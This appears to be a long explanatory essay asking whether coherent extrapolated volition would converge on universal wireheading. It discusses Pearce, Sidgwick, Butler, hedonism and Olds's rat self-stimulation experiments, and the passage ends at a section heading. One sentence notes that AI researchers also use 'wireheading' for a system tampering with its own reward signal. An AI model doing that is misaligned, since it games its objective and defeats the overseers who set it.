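# Whether Idealised Preferences Would Converge on Wireheading

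## What would it mean for idealised preferences to converge on wireheading?

Wireheading means producing pleasure by acting directly on the brain's reward systems, without the events that normally cause it. The idea comes from science fiction and experiments on rats, but it also appears in a debate about the long-run future. Suppose someone could work out what every human being would want if they knew more and reasoned better, combine the answers, and give the result to a machine powerful enough to carry it out. According to the convergence thesis, which some writers suspect is true, these corrected desires would have little in common except a desire for pleasure, and the machine would end up giving everyone permanent artificial bliss.

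The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), proposed a procedure much like this one as the goal for a superintelligent AI. He hoped it would protect love, fairness, mischief and many other things people care about. The philosopher David Pearce, in *Humans and Intelligent Machines* (2020), asked whether the procedure might instead turn humanity into nothing but pleasure. No single text sets out this suspicion in full, and it is easy to confuse with several others.

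### Wireheading and its near neighbours

Larry Niven coined the word "wirehead" in a 1969 novella. In it, a detective finds a friend who has starved to death with a transformer plugged into his head, feeding current to the pleasure centre of his brain. Pleasure ordinarily comes from something like a meal or an evening in company, and fades once that is over. The current gave the friend pleasure without either, for as long as it ran. The starvation is incidental to wireheading, because a machine able to act for all humanity could keep a wirehead fed. The convergence thesis therefore concerns a wirehead whose pleasure does not fade and whose body comes to no harm.

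The effects of real electrodes have been messier. In *Wireheading as a Possible Contributor to Civilizational Decline*, Turchin and Denkenberger (2018) retell a case that doctors published in 1986. Surgeons had put several electrodes deep in the brain of a woman with intractable pain, and stimulation through one of them also gave her erotic sensations. She took to running it at three-quarters of its maximum strength, with short bursts at full power. At her worst, she did this all day, neglected her hygiene and her family, and developed an ulcer on the finger she used to turn the dial. She begged her relatives to limit her access to the device, then demanded it back. In the last two years the report covers, she had frequent attacks of anxiety and did almost nothing.

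This patient is a poor model of a wirehead because, although she felt some pleasure, her compulsion was much stronger than the pleasure. Turchin and Denkenberger count the case as only partial stimulation of the reward system. Motivation to get something (wanting) and enjoyment of it (liking) are separable processes in the brain, so an electrode can keep a person pressing a button without making her happy. The convergence thesis is about enjoyment. If the best available wire produced mostly craving, hardly anyone would suggest that informed people would choose it.

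The experience machine, which Robert Nozick imagined in 1974, differs from wireheading. It gives its user any experiences she likes, such as those of writing a great novel or making a friend, while cutting her off from the real world. She seems to herself to be living a whole life, which could be hard or melancholy if she asked for that, whereas a wirehead need not seem to herself to be doing anything. Someone who cares only about how life seems from the inside, but wants more in it than pleasantness, has good reason to accept Nozick's machine and refuse the wire.

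Pearce's own proposal, gradients of bliss, is closer to wireheading because it too would alter the reward system directly, by rewriting genes. It would raise the hedonic set-point, the level of mood to which a person returns after good news or bad. Pearce (2012), in *The Biointelligence Explosion*, wants to raise it so far that the worst moments of the new life would feel better than the best moments of the present one. Some moments would still feel better than others, and a person could go on preferring Mozart to Morrissey. This variation is essential because Pearce holds that uniform bliss, like uniform despair, is incompatible with intelligent agency. Someone who feels equally wonderful whatever happens gets no signal that one thing is going better than another. Under Pearce's proposal, unlike in wireheading, pleasure would still rise and fall with events.

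Hedonium, also called utilitronium or orgasmium, is hypothetical matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of resources. Wireheading happens to someone who already exists, whereas filling the universe with hedonium would, as Pearce points out, destroy all existing life to use its atoms. Pearce also argues that a wirehead has no urge to wirehead others, just as a drug addict isn't driven to turn everyone else into addicts. Only an advanced civilisation that had set out to maximise pleasure everywhere would start converting the universe into hedonium, which he calls launching a utilitronium shockwave.

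AI researchers also use "wireheading" to mean a system tampering with its own reward signal. Reducing Suffering's *how likely is wireheading* is about that problem, which is separate from the question of what people would want for themselves.

### Extrapolation and aggregation

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) involves two operations. Extrapolation determines what one person would want after certain improvements. Aggregation combines many people's extrapolated preferences into one ranking or choice.

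People extrapolate each other's preferences in everyday life. In an example from Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, a friend asks you for orange juice, but you find only lemonade in the refrigerator. You bring the lemonade because he would have asked for it had he seen what was there. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would respect his decision but leave him without the diamond.

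Idealising a person's preferences involves more than supplying missing facts. Arbital lists three directions in which to extrapolate a person: more knowledge, more time to consider arguments, and better understanding of herself, with some added self-control. A man bent on revenge might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations. A campaigner against green shoes might drop the cause after seeing a printout of his emotions that showed his bitterness towards people who wear them.

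Yudkowsky puts the same idea in what he calls poetic terms. A person's extrapolated wish is what she would want if she "knew more, thought faster", and were more the person she wished she were. Because of that last condition, even a strong desire can fail to count if the person would rather not have it. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve out of a hatred that he hides from himself, but also sincerely hopes to become someone who does not hate. Yudkowsky's extrapolation weakens the hatred. The improved Fred would be horrified at the plan, so the extrapolation leaves the killing out of what Fred "really" wants.

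It is unclear whether this counts for or against wireheading, because Yudkowsky's wording supports two readings of a woman who turns down the wire. She may be like Fred with his boxes, in that she has never felt the pleasure on offer and might ask for it if she knew what it was like. Or her attraction to the wire may be like Fred's hatred, something she would want any account of her wishes to leave out.

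He also uses "distance" to measure how far an extrapolation strays from the person it started with. The lemonade case is short distance, since the friend would agree at once. A person would find a medium-distance wish obvious only after long education and argument, and would find a long-distance wish incomprehensible today. If someone now finds wireheading repellent, an extrapolation that she "would want" it is at least medium distance.

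The phrases about aggregation define the wish as humanity's, as it would be if people "had grown up farther together", and limit it to matters "where our wishes cohere rather than interfere". Coherence is the degree to which people's extrapolated preferences reinforce one another instead of conflicting, and it depends on how strongly and clearly people want things as well as how many of them do. Extrapolation and aggregation overlap in practice, because growing up together is part of the extrapolation. Other people therefore influence what each person comes to want before anyone adds up their preferences.

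Pleasure could emerge as the overall priority in two ways. Everyone who learned enough might come to want the wire above all else, in which case combining their preferences would not change the result. Or no one might put pleasure first even after learning everything, but their other aims might differ so much that pleasure is the only thing they all support. The first route depends on psychology and the second on the rule for combining preferences, so an objection to one may not apply to the other.

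Yudkowsky meant CEV as a starting procedure for asking people what solution they want, and its wording lets them revise how the extrapolation works. If people's extrapolated selves rejected the whole scheme, it would replace itself with something else or shut down in an orderly way. This protects people from an outcome they would regret on reflection, but not from one they would welcome on reflection and recoil from now. According to the convergence thesis, wireheading is such an outcome.

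Yudkowsky did not expect idealised preferences to converge on anything so simple. He writes of hundreds of drives in human psychology, and he would consider the future lost if machines shielded people from pain but cared nothing for their liberty. But he did not rule out a simple outcome by definition. He says CEV would produce the conclusion of any moral argument so compelling that every open-minded person had to accept it, though he doubts that such an argument exists. Arbital also starts from many goods, using a list by the philosopher William Frankena that includes life, consciousness, health, pleasure and contentment. It remarks that however confused people may be about the list, paperclips could hardly turn out to be its only true entry. Pleasure is a more serious candidate because it is already on the list. The convergence thesis adds that idealisation and aggregation would remove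 nearly everything else.

### Pearce's conditional

Pearce says CEV assumes that idealised human values will be consistent and yet rich and complex. But if some version of psychological hedonism is substantially correct, he asks, "might CEV actually entail converting ourselves into utilitronium / hedonium"? Psychological hedonism is the claim that everything people ultimately desire is their own pleasure and the absence of pain. On that view, the music lover, the parent and the martyr all pursue the same end by different means, and a procedure that separated ends from means would find that end in each of them.

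He then turns to ignorance, quoting a junkie's advice not to try heroin because it's too good. He suggests that, compared with pure hedonium, heroin would be less fun than an aspirin, and that people may not understand what they are missing. This argument has the same structure as the example of Fred and the boxes, with bliss in place of the diamond.

Pearce raises this as a question and does not recommend the result, which he thinks would defeat CEV's purpose. Nor does he commit himself to the question's premise. In the 2012 chapter, which does not discuss CEV, he calls the pleasure principle simplistic as it stands, but argues that even a weak version with many exceptions would make happiness an "attractor" for rational minds. He reasons that if people strive for happiness much of the time, smarter people will look for easier and more reliable ways of getting it. That seems right, and it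 gives a reason to expect much happier futures. But people who strive for happiness much of the time may also have other aims, and they would converge on hedonium only if they gave those up.

There is also a gap between the conditional's two halves. Psychological hedonism gives each person a desire for her *own* pleasure. Somebody with only that desire has an excellent reason to accept the wire but no reason to want distant galaxies full of bliss that she will never feel. She may even have a reason to object, if turning her into hedonium would end her existence. Pearce would answer that everyday ideas about personal identity are shaky and that a superintelligence might not respect them. He also warns that it is a fallacy to infer that everyone seeks universal happiness because everyone seeks happiness; Genghis Khan, for example, did not. Pearce tries to close the gap with a superintelligence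 that understands every first-person perspective from within and acts impartially on all of them. But CEV extrapolates human wishes, so it would yield impartial concern only if humans acquired that concern during the extrapolation. Psychological hedonism, if true, therefore supports wireheading for existing people much better than it supports hedonium.

Psychological hedonism is a claim about motives, while hedonism about well-being is the claim that only pleasure and pain make a life go better or worse for the person living it. The two are independent, so a philosopher could think that only pleasure is good for people and also that people would go on wanting other things however much they learned. CEV works from what people would want, so hedonism about well-being affects its result only if the argument for hedonism would persuade them.

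### Five premises

Without the assumption that pleasure is all anyone wants, the route from ordinary human desires to universal wireheading has five steps:

1. Everyone desires pleasure.
2. Idealisation keeps that desire or strengthens it.
3. People's other desires fade under idealisation, or conflict with one another.
4. Aggregation favours what people share.
5. Wireheading is the best way to satisfy what remains.

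Strong psychological hedonism, the view that pleasure is all anyone ultimately wants, would make step 3 unnecessary, because there would be no other ultimate desires to fade. Very few people would dispute a weaker reading of step 1, which says only that everyone wants pleasure among other things. But the weaker the reading, the more the argument depends on steps 3 and 4.

Suppose three women each have 100 points to divide among the things they want after full reflection. Each puts 40 on her own pleasure. The first puts her other 60 on raising her children, the second on proving a theorem, and the third on worship. Pleasure gets 120 points in total and each of the other aims gets 60, although all three women rank pleasure second. A rule that selects the single most widely supported aim would pick pleasure, but nothing in the example requires choosing only one. A world in which all three enjoy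 themselves and also pursue their other aims satisfies all 300 points without wireheading. For pleasure to crowd out the other aims, those aims must conflict with each other, as they would if the third woman wanted everybody to worship and the second wanted nobody to. So the second half of step 3, about conflict, matters as much as the first.

The word "share" is also ambiguous in this example. Each of the three women wants pleasure for herself, so their wishes are more compatible than identical, since one woman can have bliss without depriving another of it. A rule that rewards compatible wishes will favour pleasure, but there may be no single state of affairs that all three want, which a different rule might require.

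*Convergence and Compromise*, by the research organisation Forethought, offers a counterpoint on steps 3 and 4. It points out that health, wealth and autonomy are useful for almost any goal. People with very different outlooks agree on the value of these goods today, which can make humanity look close to a common set of values, but this agreement tells us little about what people want for its own sake. A defender of the convergence thesis could accept this and add that pleasure is what is left once the merely useful goods are set aside. But people's ultimate aims could instead turn out to be scattered, with pleasure as one among many, and present-day agreement doesn't show which of these outcomes to expect.

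Step 5 depends heavily on step 3, although it looks easy. If the desire for pleasure were the only one that survived, a steady maximum would beat any arrangement with ups and downs. But if even a modest desire to go on thinking, or to know one's children, also survived, gradients of bliss would become a strong competitor, because they offer enormous pleasure and preserve these other things. Pearce recommends them partly because he thinks they would conserve most of people's existing preferences.

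Someone who gave each of the five steps an 80% chance of being true, and treated them as independent, would give the whole argument about a 33% chance. The steps are not independent, since strong evidence for psychological hedonism would make several of them more likely at once. Still, the figure illustrates how an argument can look plausible at every step and be more likely wrong than right.

### Strong form, weak form and lower bound

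The strong form of the convergence thesis is that extrapolating and combining everyone's preferences would lead to wireheading for everyone. This is the form that alarms people, and it requires demanding versions of all five premises. Step 3, for instance, has to hold for practically every desire that competes with wireheading, in practically every person.

The weak form is that wireheading would be the result for some people, or would be one part of a mixed result, such as a world in which everyone spent some years of a long life wireheading and the rest on other things. This form is much easier to defend, but it risks being trivial, because almost any free and technically advanced society would contain a few people who chose wireheading, and CEV might do no more than let them. It becomes interesting when wireheading makes up a large share of the result, or when the procedure would favour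 wireheading rather than merely permit it.

The separate lower-bound thesis is that a future must be at least as good as universal wireheading to count as an acceptable utopia. It sets a standard for judging futures without predicting what anyone would choose, and what "at least as good" means depends on who is judging and by what measure. Someone can accept the lower bound and still expect idealised humanity to choose something far more varied. It is also possible to believe the convergence thesis but deny that the wirehead world is good at all, and anyone who does so has an argument against handing the future to CEV.

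## Is pleasure the one thing that everyone wants?

The convergence thesis starts from the premise that everyone desires pleasure, and Pearce's argument makes this look much firmer than most generalisations about what people want. People say they want very different things. One person wants to serve God, another wants to see a rival humiliated, and billions of such wishes conflict or are hard to compare. But Pearce expects people to give similar reports about drugs that activate the brain's mu-opioid receptors, which play a large part in pleasure. Volunteers who had never taken an opioid would consistently like heroin most, then methadone, then codeine. A high dose of a drug that fully activates the receptors would reliably make them euphoric, and a drug with the opposite action would make them miserable. Other vertebrates have much the same system, and animals will work harder for heroin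 than for codeine.

Pearce concludes that hedonic tone, meaning how pleasant or unpleasant an experience feels, can be compared between people, and even between species, in a way that preferences cannot. A good enough brain scanner could measure how much someone enjoys a painting, an ideology or a joke by how strongly it activates her reward pathways. He would therefore find the mechanism that makes things seem valuable and have a superintelligence maximise that, rather than try to reconcile everybody's preferences.

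The drug experiment is only a proposal, but suppose it produced the result Pearce predicts. Everyone would then agree on how to rank three drugs, but they could still disagree about how much pleasure matters compared with other things. Nearly everyone can also rank lemon juice, milk and honey by sweetness, and that ranking doesn't show how much honey anyone wants or what she would give up to get it. A shared ranking doesn't supply a common unit either, since two volunteers could both prefer heroin to codeine while one of them got twice as much pleasure from each. To compare the two volunteers, Pearce must also assume that similar activity in similar brains feels equally good. That assumption is reasonable and probably does make pleasure easier to compare than wishes about God or rivals, but people may want something that is harder to measure.

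Pearce would reply that pleasure drives all the other wants. People with severe depression often cannot value anything except relief, and effective treatment restores their ability to care about things without determining which things. In *Happiness, Ethics, & Consciousness* (Pearce and Raal, 2025), Pearce says that the more intensely pleasurable an experience feels, the more meaningful it seems. He has also imagined a community of fanatical mathematicians who scorn wireheading and sincerely care about theorems rather than happiness. If their hedonic tone were raised far enough, he says, their lives as mathematicians would feel so much more valuable that they would never want to go back.

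This shows, at most, that people need a working pleasure system to care about anything. When a depressed father recovers, he regains his interest in his daughter and his garden, but he may have no particular interest in his own hedonic tone. The mathematicians also still want theorems. Their case is a good argument for gradients of bliss but a poor one for wireheading, because only the former would let them keep doing mathematics.

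A more radical sceptic would say that the father and the mathematicians are wrong about themselves. On this view, valuing something is just predicting that it will feel good and pursuing it for that reason. You carry on if it does feel good, and otherwise you conclude that you predicted badly and try something else. People who insist that they value truth, or their children, apart from any reward may be mistaking a feeling about an imagined outcome for concern with the outcome itself.

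People do drop pursuits that turn out hollow, but the sceptic has trouble explaining desires whose fulfilment a person will never hear about. In *Animals’ Pleasures*, the philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2023) retell Derek Parfit's example of a traveller who meets a likeable stranger on a train. As they arrive, she tells him that she has a life-threatening illness, then disappears into the crowd. He strongly wants her to recover and will never know whether she does. De Lazari-Radek and Singer, who are hedonists about well-being, use the case to question whether her recovery would be in his interest. But they don't deny that he wants it, and he can't be expecting to feel good when it happens. The sceptic might say that he enjoys picturing her healthy, but he could enjoy that whether or not she lived, and he would presumably still rather she lived.

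We can also explain valuing without mentioning feelings. Suppose a machine lists its possible actions, predicts how many paperclips each would produce, and takes the one with the highest number. It would not choose to alter its own records to show an astronomical number of paperclips, because its present model of the world predicts that altering records makes no new paperclips. The machine uses predictions to choose, but it promotes paperclips. Whether or not humans work this way, the idea of valuing an outcome for itself is coherent.

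### The felt goodness of pleasure

Some hedonists instead defend the appeal of pleasure by arguing that anyone who feels it can tell that it is good. They often begin with the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, who defines pleasure in *Methods of Ethics* as a feeling that a person, while having it, apprehends as desirable "when considered merely as feeling". The person need not put this judgement into words, and it is about the feeling alone, not its causes or consequences. By this definition, last night's drinking was pleasant if it felt desirable at the time, even if the drinker regrets it now.

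Sidgwick had considered defining pleasure simply as the kind of feeling people try to get and keep. He rejected this because the strength of the urge does not always match the pleasantness of the feeling. Tickling gives most people a strong urge to make it stop, but it is hardly painful, and people can desire an exciting pleasure more strongly than its pleasantness warrants. De Lazari-Radek and Singer adopt the definition he chose instead, and take "desirable" to mean "worthy of desire" rather than merely "desired". On this reading, anyone who has felt a pleasure has already judged it, if only implicitly, to be worth having.

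Sinhababu, in *The epistemic argument for hedonism*, tries to get from there to the conclusion that pleasure is the only thing anyone has good reason to believe valuable. He begins with moral disagreement. In the *Odyssey*, Telemachus hangs twelve servant women for insolence and for sleeping with his mother's suitors, and the poem treats this as a minor event in a happy ending. Sinhababu argues that so much disagreement implies widespread error, so most ways of forming moral beliefs must be unreliable, and we should keep only the beliefs that come from a reliable one. The only reliable way he knows of to first learn that anything is good is to look inward at what an experience is like. Someone looking at a lemon can tell that her experience of yellow is bright, and in the same way someone enjoying herself can tell that her experience is good. Sinhababu says he occasionally doubts this, but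 is convinced again when he eats or drinks something that tastes pleasant.

Sharon Hewitt Rawlette, in *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts*, goes further and holds that "intrinsically good" means having this felt quality. She imagines a scientist making an inventory of everything in conscious experience. After the colours, sounds and smells, two qualities remain that the scientist can describe only as "good" and "bad". Different things please people in different cultures, but Hewitt Rawlette thinks the quality itself is the same everywhere. If someone earnestly told us that pleasant feelings were intrinsically bad in every way, we would wonder whether she meant the same thing by "pleasant".

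She also has evidence that feelings move people when neutral information does not. Paul Brand spent years developing gloves and socks with pressure sensors for leprosy patients who could not feel pain in their hands and feet. The sensors warned the patients when they were injuring themselves, but the patients carried on anyway. Brand's team then tried a system that caused pain in a part of the body that could still feel it, and the patients switched it off. They evidently cared about avoiding pain, but they presumably also wanted to keep their fingers, so it would be strange to infer that freedom from pain was what they wanted most on reflection.

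Joe Carlsmith, in *Against meta-ethical hedonism* (2022), thinks that arguments from the felt goodness of pleasure fail. If the value of pleasure is something beyond the pleasant feeling, then direct acquaintance with the feeling does not acquaint anyone with its value. Hewitt Rawlette can answer that the goodness is the felt quality itself. That removes the gap between feeling and value, but makes it less clear why noticing the quality should settle how much of one's life to devote to it. Most people would agree that, other things being equal, pleasure is nice to have and there is nothing wrong with it. The claim that more of it is always better is much more controversial, and introspection on a pleasant taste doesn't obviously establish it.

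A bigger difficulty for the convergence thesis is showing that only pleasure is good. By attending to her pleasure, a person might learn that it is good, but she could not learn that friendship isn't. Sinhababu's argument that pleasure is the only good depends on casting doubt on every other moral belief, and he accepts that hedonism is counterintuitive. And, as with hedonism about well-being, someone he persuaded could still want other things, such as her children's success.

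### One feeling or many

The arguments so far depend on there being a single thing, pleasantness, for everyone to want. The philosopher Fred Feldman denies this in *Utilitarianism, hedonism, and desert* (1997). Many philosophers have supposed that pleasure is one special sensation, but Feldman says that "there simply is no such feeling". A hot bath, a won chess match and a friend's good news have very little in common as experiences. Feldman thinks pleasure is fundamentally an attitude. According to attitudinal theories, all the experiences we call pleasures are united by how the person having them regards them, for instance by her enjoying them or wanting to have them while they last.

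Those who believe that all pleasures share a feeling reply that it is easy to miss. Sinhababu compares it to brightness. Looking at a lemon is very different from looking at the sky on a sunny day, but both experiences are bright. In the same way, different pleasures all feel good. De Lazari-Radek and Singer borrow a phrase from neuroscientists who describe pleasure as a "niceness gloss" that the brain adds to a sensation. The same song can delight someone one day and annoy them the next, although it sounds no different, because the gloss has gone. On this account, solving a philosophical problem and eating a good dessert are different experiences with the same kind of gloss.

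Hewitt Rawlette cites research by Michel Cabanac and others in which people rated pleasures and displeasures, both physical and mental, on a common scale. Their later choices tended to maximise the total of their own ratings. This is some evidence that pleasures share a common feeling, but people can also rate flats or job offers on a common scale, and no one thinks all good flats share a sensation. The ratings might just reflect how much the subjects wanted each experience. The result is more interesting as evidence about motivation, because it suggests that people trade pleasures off against each other much as a hedonist would predict. It doesn't show that they would trade pleasure off against a child's welfare or a religious vow in the same way.

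Both sides of this dispute cite Sidgwick. Feldman lists him among those who have made it clear that pleasures are disparate, while de Lazari-Radek and Singer combine his definition with the common gloss. In *Sidgwick on Pleasure*, Shaver (2016) argues for a position between the two, on which a pleasure is a feeling that *appears desirable* as a feeling. The person need not actually desire it, and it need not have a particular feel.

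The dispute matters here because it affects whether a wire could give everyone the same thing. If all pleasures share one felt quality, engineers could in principle isolate it, increase it and give it to everyone. If pleasures share only an attitude, "everyone wants pleasure" comes close to saying that everyone wants the experiences they want, which is true but doesn't identify anything that people want in common. A wire might still give each person an experience they were glad to be having, but the experience could differ from person to person, and for some it might have to include believing that they had proved a theorem or been forgiven. Such a device would be closer to Nozick's experience machine. Sinhababu himself allows that if good feelings turn out to differ fundamentally, each will have its own kind of goodness, in which case there would be no single quantity of pleasure to maximise.

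The view that all pleasures share a common feeling seems somewhat more plausible than the view that pleasure is defined by our attitudes. Sidgwick's tickling example and the separation of wanting from liking in the brain both count against defining pleasure by desire, although an attitudinal theory can appeal to some other attitude. But even if the convergence thesis is right that pleasures share a single feeling, that doesn't settle how strongly people want that feeling compared with everything else.

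### Butler's reply to psychological hedonism

If psychological hedonism is true, people ultimately want only pleasure, which would settle the question. John Stuart Mill thought hardly anyone would dispute this, and wrote that desiring a thing and finding it pleasant are two names for the same psychological fact. Sidgwick pointed out that Mill was relying on an ambiguity. We say that a man does "as he pleases" when we mean only that he does what he chooses. The claim that people desire what is pleasant is trivially true, even of martyrs, if "pleasant" means "attractive to the will", but it needs evidence if "pleasant" means a kind of feeling.

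The classic case against the view that everyone wants only pleasure comes from Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century bishop. His *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel* distinguishes self-love, the general desire for one's own happiness, from particular appetites and passions such as hunger, ambition, revenge and affection for a friend, which aim at things outside the person. Butler asks why eating food gives more enjoyment than swallowing a stone, and answers that we have an appetite for food and none for stones. The enjoyment depends on the appetite, so the appetite must be for the food and not for the enjoyment. He thinks happiness in general also consists in getting things we already wanted, so a creature that desired only its own happiness would have no way to be happy.

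Butler also deals with the suspicion that every desire is selfish because the person who satisfies it gets the satisfaction. The fact that a desire is *hers* doesn't determine what it is a desire for. If we call every desire "self-love", we will need new words to distinguish a man who calmly calculates his own advantage from one who "runs upon certain ruin" to harm an enemy or help a friend.

Sidgwick thought Butler had overstated how far pleasure depends on desires for other things. Many pleasures, such as an unexpected pleasant smell, don't depend on an earlier desire, and Sidgwick could imagine a creature whose basic desires were all for pleasures like that. Direct stimulation of the brain would be the extreme case. If every pleasure required an appetite for something else, a wirehead who had lost interest in everything else could feel no pleasure, and there is no good reason to believe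 that. So Butler didn't prove that a life of pure pleasure is impossible.

The remaining claim is about actual people, and Sidgwick supports it with observations that seem hard to explain away. He distinguishes hunger, which is an impulse to eat, from a gourmand's desire for the pleasure of eating, since the gourmand will sometimes put off a meal, or work up an appetite, to enjoy the meal more. Someone sitting down to a game usually wants an exciting contest and doesn't yet care who wins, but he has to start caring to enjoy the contest fully. People who see others suffer often feel distressed themselves, and they are sometimes tempted to end that distress in the easiest way, by thinking about something else. They can also feel a quite different impulse, to relieve the suffering, and they may follow it even if they give up considerable pleasure to do so.

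The game is an instance of what Sidgwick calls the fundamental paradox of hedonism. People who focus on their own pleasure miss many of the best pleasures, because those come only to people absorbed in something else, such as an artist in her work. The paradox, which is sometimes treated as an objection to pursuing pleasure at all, is a weaker objection to wireheading, because a wire would produce the feeling without the absorption. A dedicated hedonist therefore has all the more reason to want one. The paradox is better evidence about motives, because it suggests that people routinely want things other than pleasure.

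A psychological hedonist can still say that pleasure is the unconscious aim of everything people do. Sidgwick conceded that this would be difficult to disprove, since some pleasure normally accompanies success, but he saw no clear way to test claims about unconscious aims. Another argument is that pleasure explains some actions and, with enough ingenuity, could explain all of them, and one explanation is better than many. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that this shows, at most, that hedonism is the most unified theory of motivation, and we want more from such a theory than unity. For example, the theory that people eat only for the salt might be the most unified theory of diet, but it is false.

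### People who turn pleasure down

If people also want things other than pleasure, some of them will give up pleasure to get those things. Ascetics are the obvious candidates for people who have no desire for pleasure at all, but a hermit who fasts in the hope of union with God may expect a joy greater than any meal could give him, so his fasting doesn't show that he is indifferent to pleasure. Buddhist teaching is a harder case, because it traces suffering to craving, including the craving for pleasure. A Buddhist who wants to be free of craving can still enjoy pleasant feelings when they come, but she wants to stop pursuing them. By Yudkowsky's standard, which gives weight to the person someone wishes she were, that wish should count against her desire for pleasure.

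Sidgwick discusses a Stoic who recognises that he is feeling pleasure but denies that it is in any degree ultimately desirable. Sidgwick thinks the Stoic should admit that the feeling *seems* desirable and say that philosophy has shown this appearance to be an illusion. Sinhababu similarly says that when people feel guilty about sex and conclude that sexual pleasure is bad, introspection inclines them to think it good, but guilt inclines them more strongly to think it bad. Both replies protect the claim that pleasure appears good to everyone who feels it, but they give no reason to expect that everyone will pursue it.

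De Lazari-Radek and Singer take a stranger example from John Rawls, a man whose chief desire is to count blades of grass. Counting gives him no pleasure, and he wouldn't be miserable without it. They think his desire is irrational and would try to persuade him to do things he would enjoy, "even if at present pleasure is not something he desires". So two prominent hedonists can conceive of a person who doesn't want pleasure. He is imaginary, and probably very few people are like him, but their argument that pleasure would be good for him doesn't depend on his wanting it.

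Grief is more ordinary and more troublesome for the convergence thesis. Suppose a woman whose son has died could take a pill that would make her cheerful by the evening, with no side effects. Many people in her position would refuse it because they would think it wrong to be cheerful, or feel that the grief was part of loving their child, and not because they expected to be happier in the long run. She may still enjoy her coffee the next morning and be glad of it, so she is not a counterexample to the claim that everyone wants some pleasure. But she does not want as much pleasure as she can get, and she cares what it is about. Some climbers and polar explorers accept months of misery for a few minutes at a summit or a pole, and it is doubtful that going brings them more pleasure than misery overall.

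Almost everyone, then, wants pleasure in the sense that they would take more of it if nothing else changed. This agreement is unusually wide, but it does not show that anyone wants only pleasure, or even ranks it first, because the condition that nothing else changes means they give up nothing to get it. Wireheading changes nearly everything else. Two people might both say that bliss is good and that more of it is better, yet one might give up an evening with her daughter for a sufficiently wonderful hour, while the other might not do so for any amount of bliss.

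### Bliss or the end of suffering

Psychological hedonism combines the desire for pleasure with the desire to avoid pain, but the two may differ in strength. De Lazari-Radek and Singer imagine a good fairy who offers you an hour of the greatest pleasure you have ever felt, and an evil fairy who adds the condition that you also endure an hour of the greatest pain you have ever felt. They would refuse this offer, and they suspect that people can feel greater extremes of pain than of pleasure. They believe most people would accept if the pain were only a mild headache lasting a minute. Negative utilitarians, who think that only the reduction of suffering matters, would have to refuse even then.

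This part of the convergence thesis relies on Pearce's argument about opioids, but Pearce is a negative utilitarian. *The Hedonistic Imperative* (Pearce and Joy, 2025) discusses his view that the only thing that matters ethically is abolishing all experience below hedonic zero, the point where life feels neither good nor bad. In the version he accepts, happiness breaks ties between futures with equal amounts of suffering. He still recommends superhuman bliss, partly because he wants to eliminate disappointment, boredom and even the faintest regret that life might have been better. He also considers it an advantage that negative utilitarianism would not oblige a superintelligence to destroy a blissful civilisation to make hedonium.

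This is a surprising position for someone who has urged a superintelligence to fill the cosmos with states of extraordinary value, and Pearce acknowledges the difficulty. He thinks that no one in agony can seriously ask whether the agony is bad. But he told Raal that if feeling agony is enough to show that it is bad, feeling pleasure ought to be enough to show that it is good, and he calls this "a critical challenge for negative utilitarianism". Pearce agreed with Raal that he would choose a universe of hedonium over one with no life in it. This is consistent with his view because neither universe contains any suffering, so happiness can decide between them. He would rather have a civilisation living on gradients of bliss, surrounded by hedonium.

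Pearce may be wrong that suffering has this kind of priority in ethics, but people seem more likely to share a wish to escape agony than a wish for extreme pleasure, and fewer would object to it. Pearce asks us to imagine an alien civilisation that has got rid of suffering, and he doubts that more than a tiny fraction of people would urge the aliens to bring it back. He is probably right, but his aliens live on gradients of bliss, not as wireheads. Wanting to be rid of agony gives no reason to prefer a wirehead's life to theirs.

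## Does the brain want what it enjoys?

Butler and Sidgwick argued from ordinary experience that people want things other than pleasure. A psychological hedonist can answer with experiments in which animals appear to choose pleasure over food, rest and safety. These experiments began when the psychologist James Olds was using a hand-held button to give a rat brief electric shocks to the brain. He noticed that the rat kept returning to where it had received the last shock, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *James Olds* (1999). Olds and Milner (1954) reported the effect in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, and Olds spent the next few years measuring what rats would do to get the current.

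*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) describes the usual method. A rat with two fine silver wires deep in its brain sat in a small box with a pedal. Stepping on the pedal sent a weak current through the wires for at most half a second, and the rat had to let go and press again to get more. It got no other reward for pressing. When the pedal did nothing, rats pressed it about 25 times in the first hour, because it lay in front of the only opening in the box, and about five times an hour or less after that. With the wires in a rewarding place, they pressed at least 200 times an hour. In the back of the hypothalamus, the rate was often about 5,000 an hour, and the highest rates anywhere reached 7,000, or nearly two presses a second.

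The rats would also work for the current. Hungry rats learned a maze to reach the pedal almost as fast as other hungry rats learned it to reach food. Their first run of the day, before they had felt any current that day, took over 100 seconds on the first day and 12 on the fourth. In another test, rats had to cross a grid that shocked their feet. Well-fed rats put up with more pain to reach the current than rats that had gone 24 hours without food did to reach a meal. One rat pressed the pedal more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then carried on at the same rate. The effect depended on where the wires were. A rat with wires in the septal area, further forward, pressed 1,000 times in a one-hour session, and the same number in total when it had the pedal for a whole day.

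The essay *Wirehead Hedonism*, which argues for engineering lifelong happiness, concludes from this kind of research that stimulating the brain's pleasure centres "never palls". If so, the rats had found something better than anything in nature, and they look like good evidence for the convergence thesis, because they knew what the wire was like and gave up nearly everything else for it.

But pressing a pedal shows only that something makes the animal press it again. The current might feel wonderful, or it might make the pedal almost irresistible without feeling like much. A man who is afraid of burglars may check the front door thirty times before bed and get angry if his wife tries to stop him, without enjoying any of it. The rats in the maze ran quickly before the first pulse of the day, so each pulse wasn't merely triggering the next press, but this doesn't show that they enjoyed what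 they were running towards. *Pleasure systems in the brain* (Berridge and Kringelbach, 2015) notes that Olds, in his last publication, left open whether the successful electrodes all produced pleasure.

### Electrodes in people

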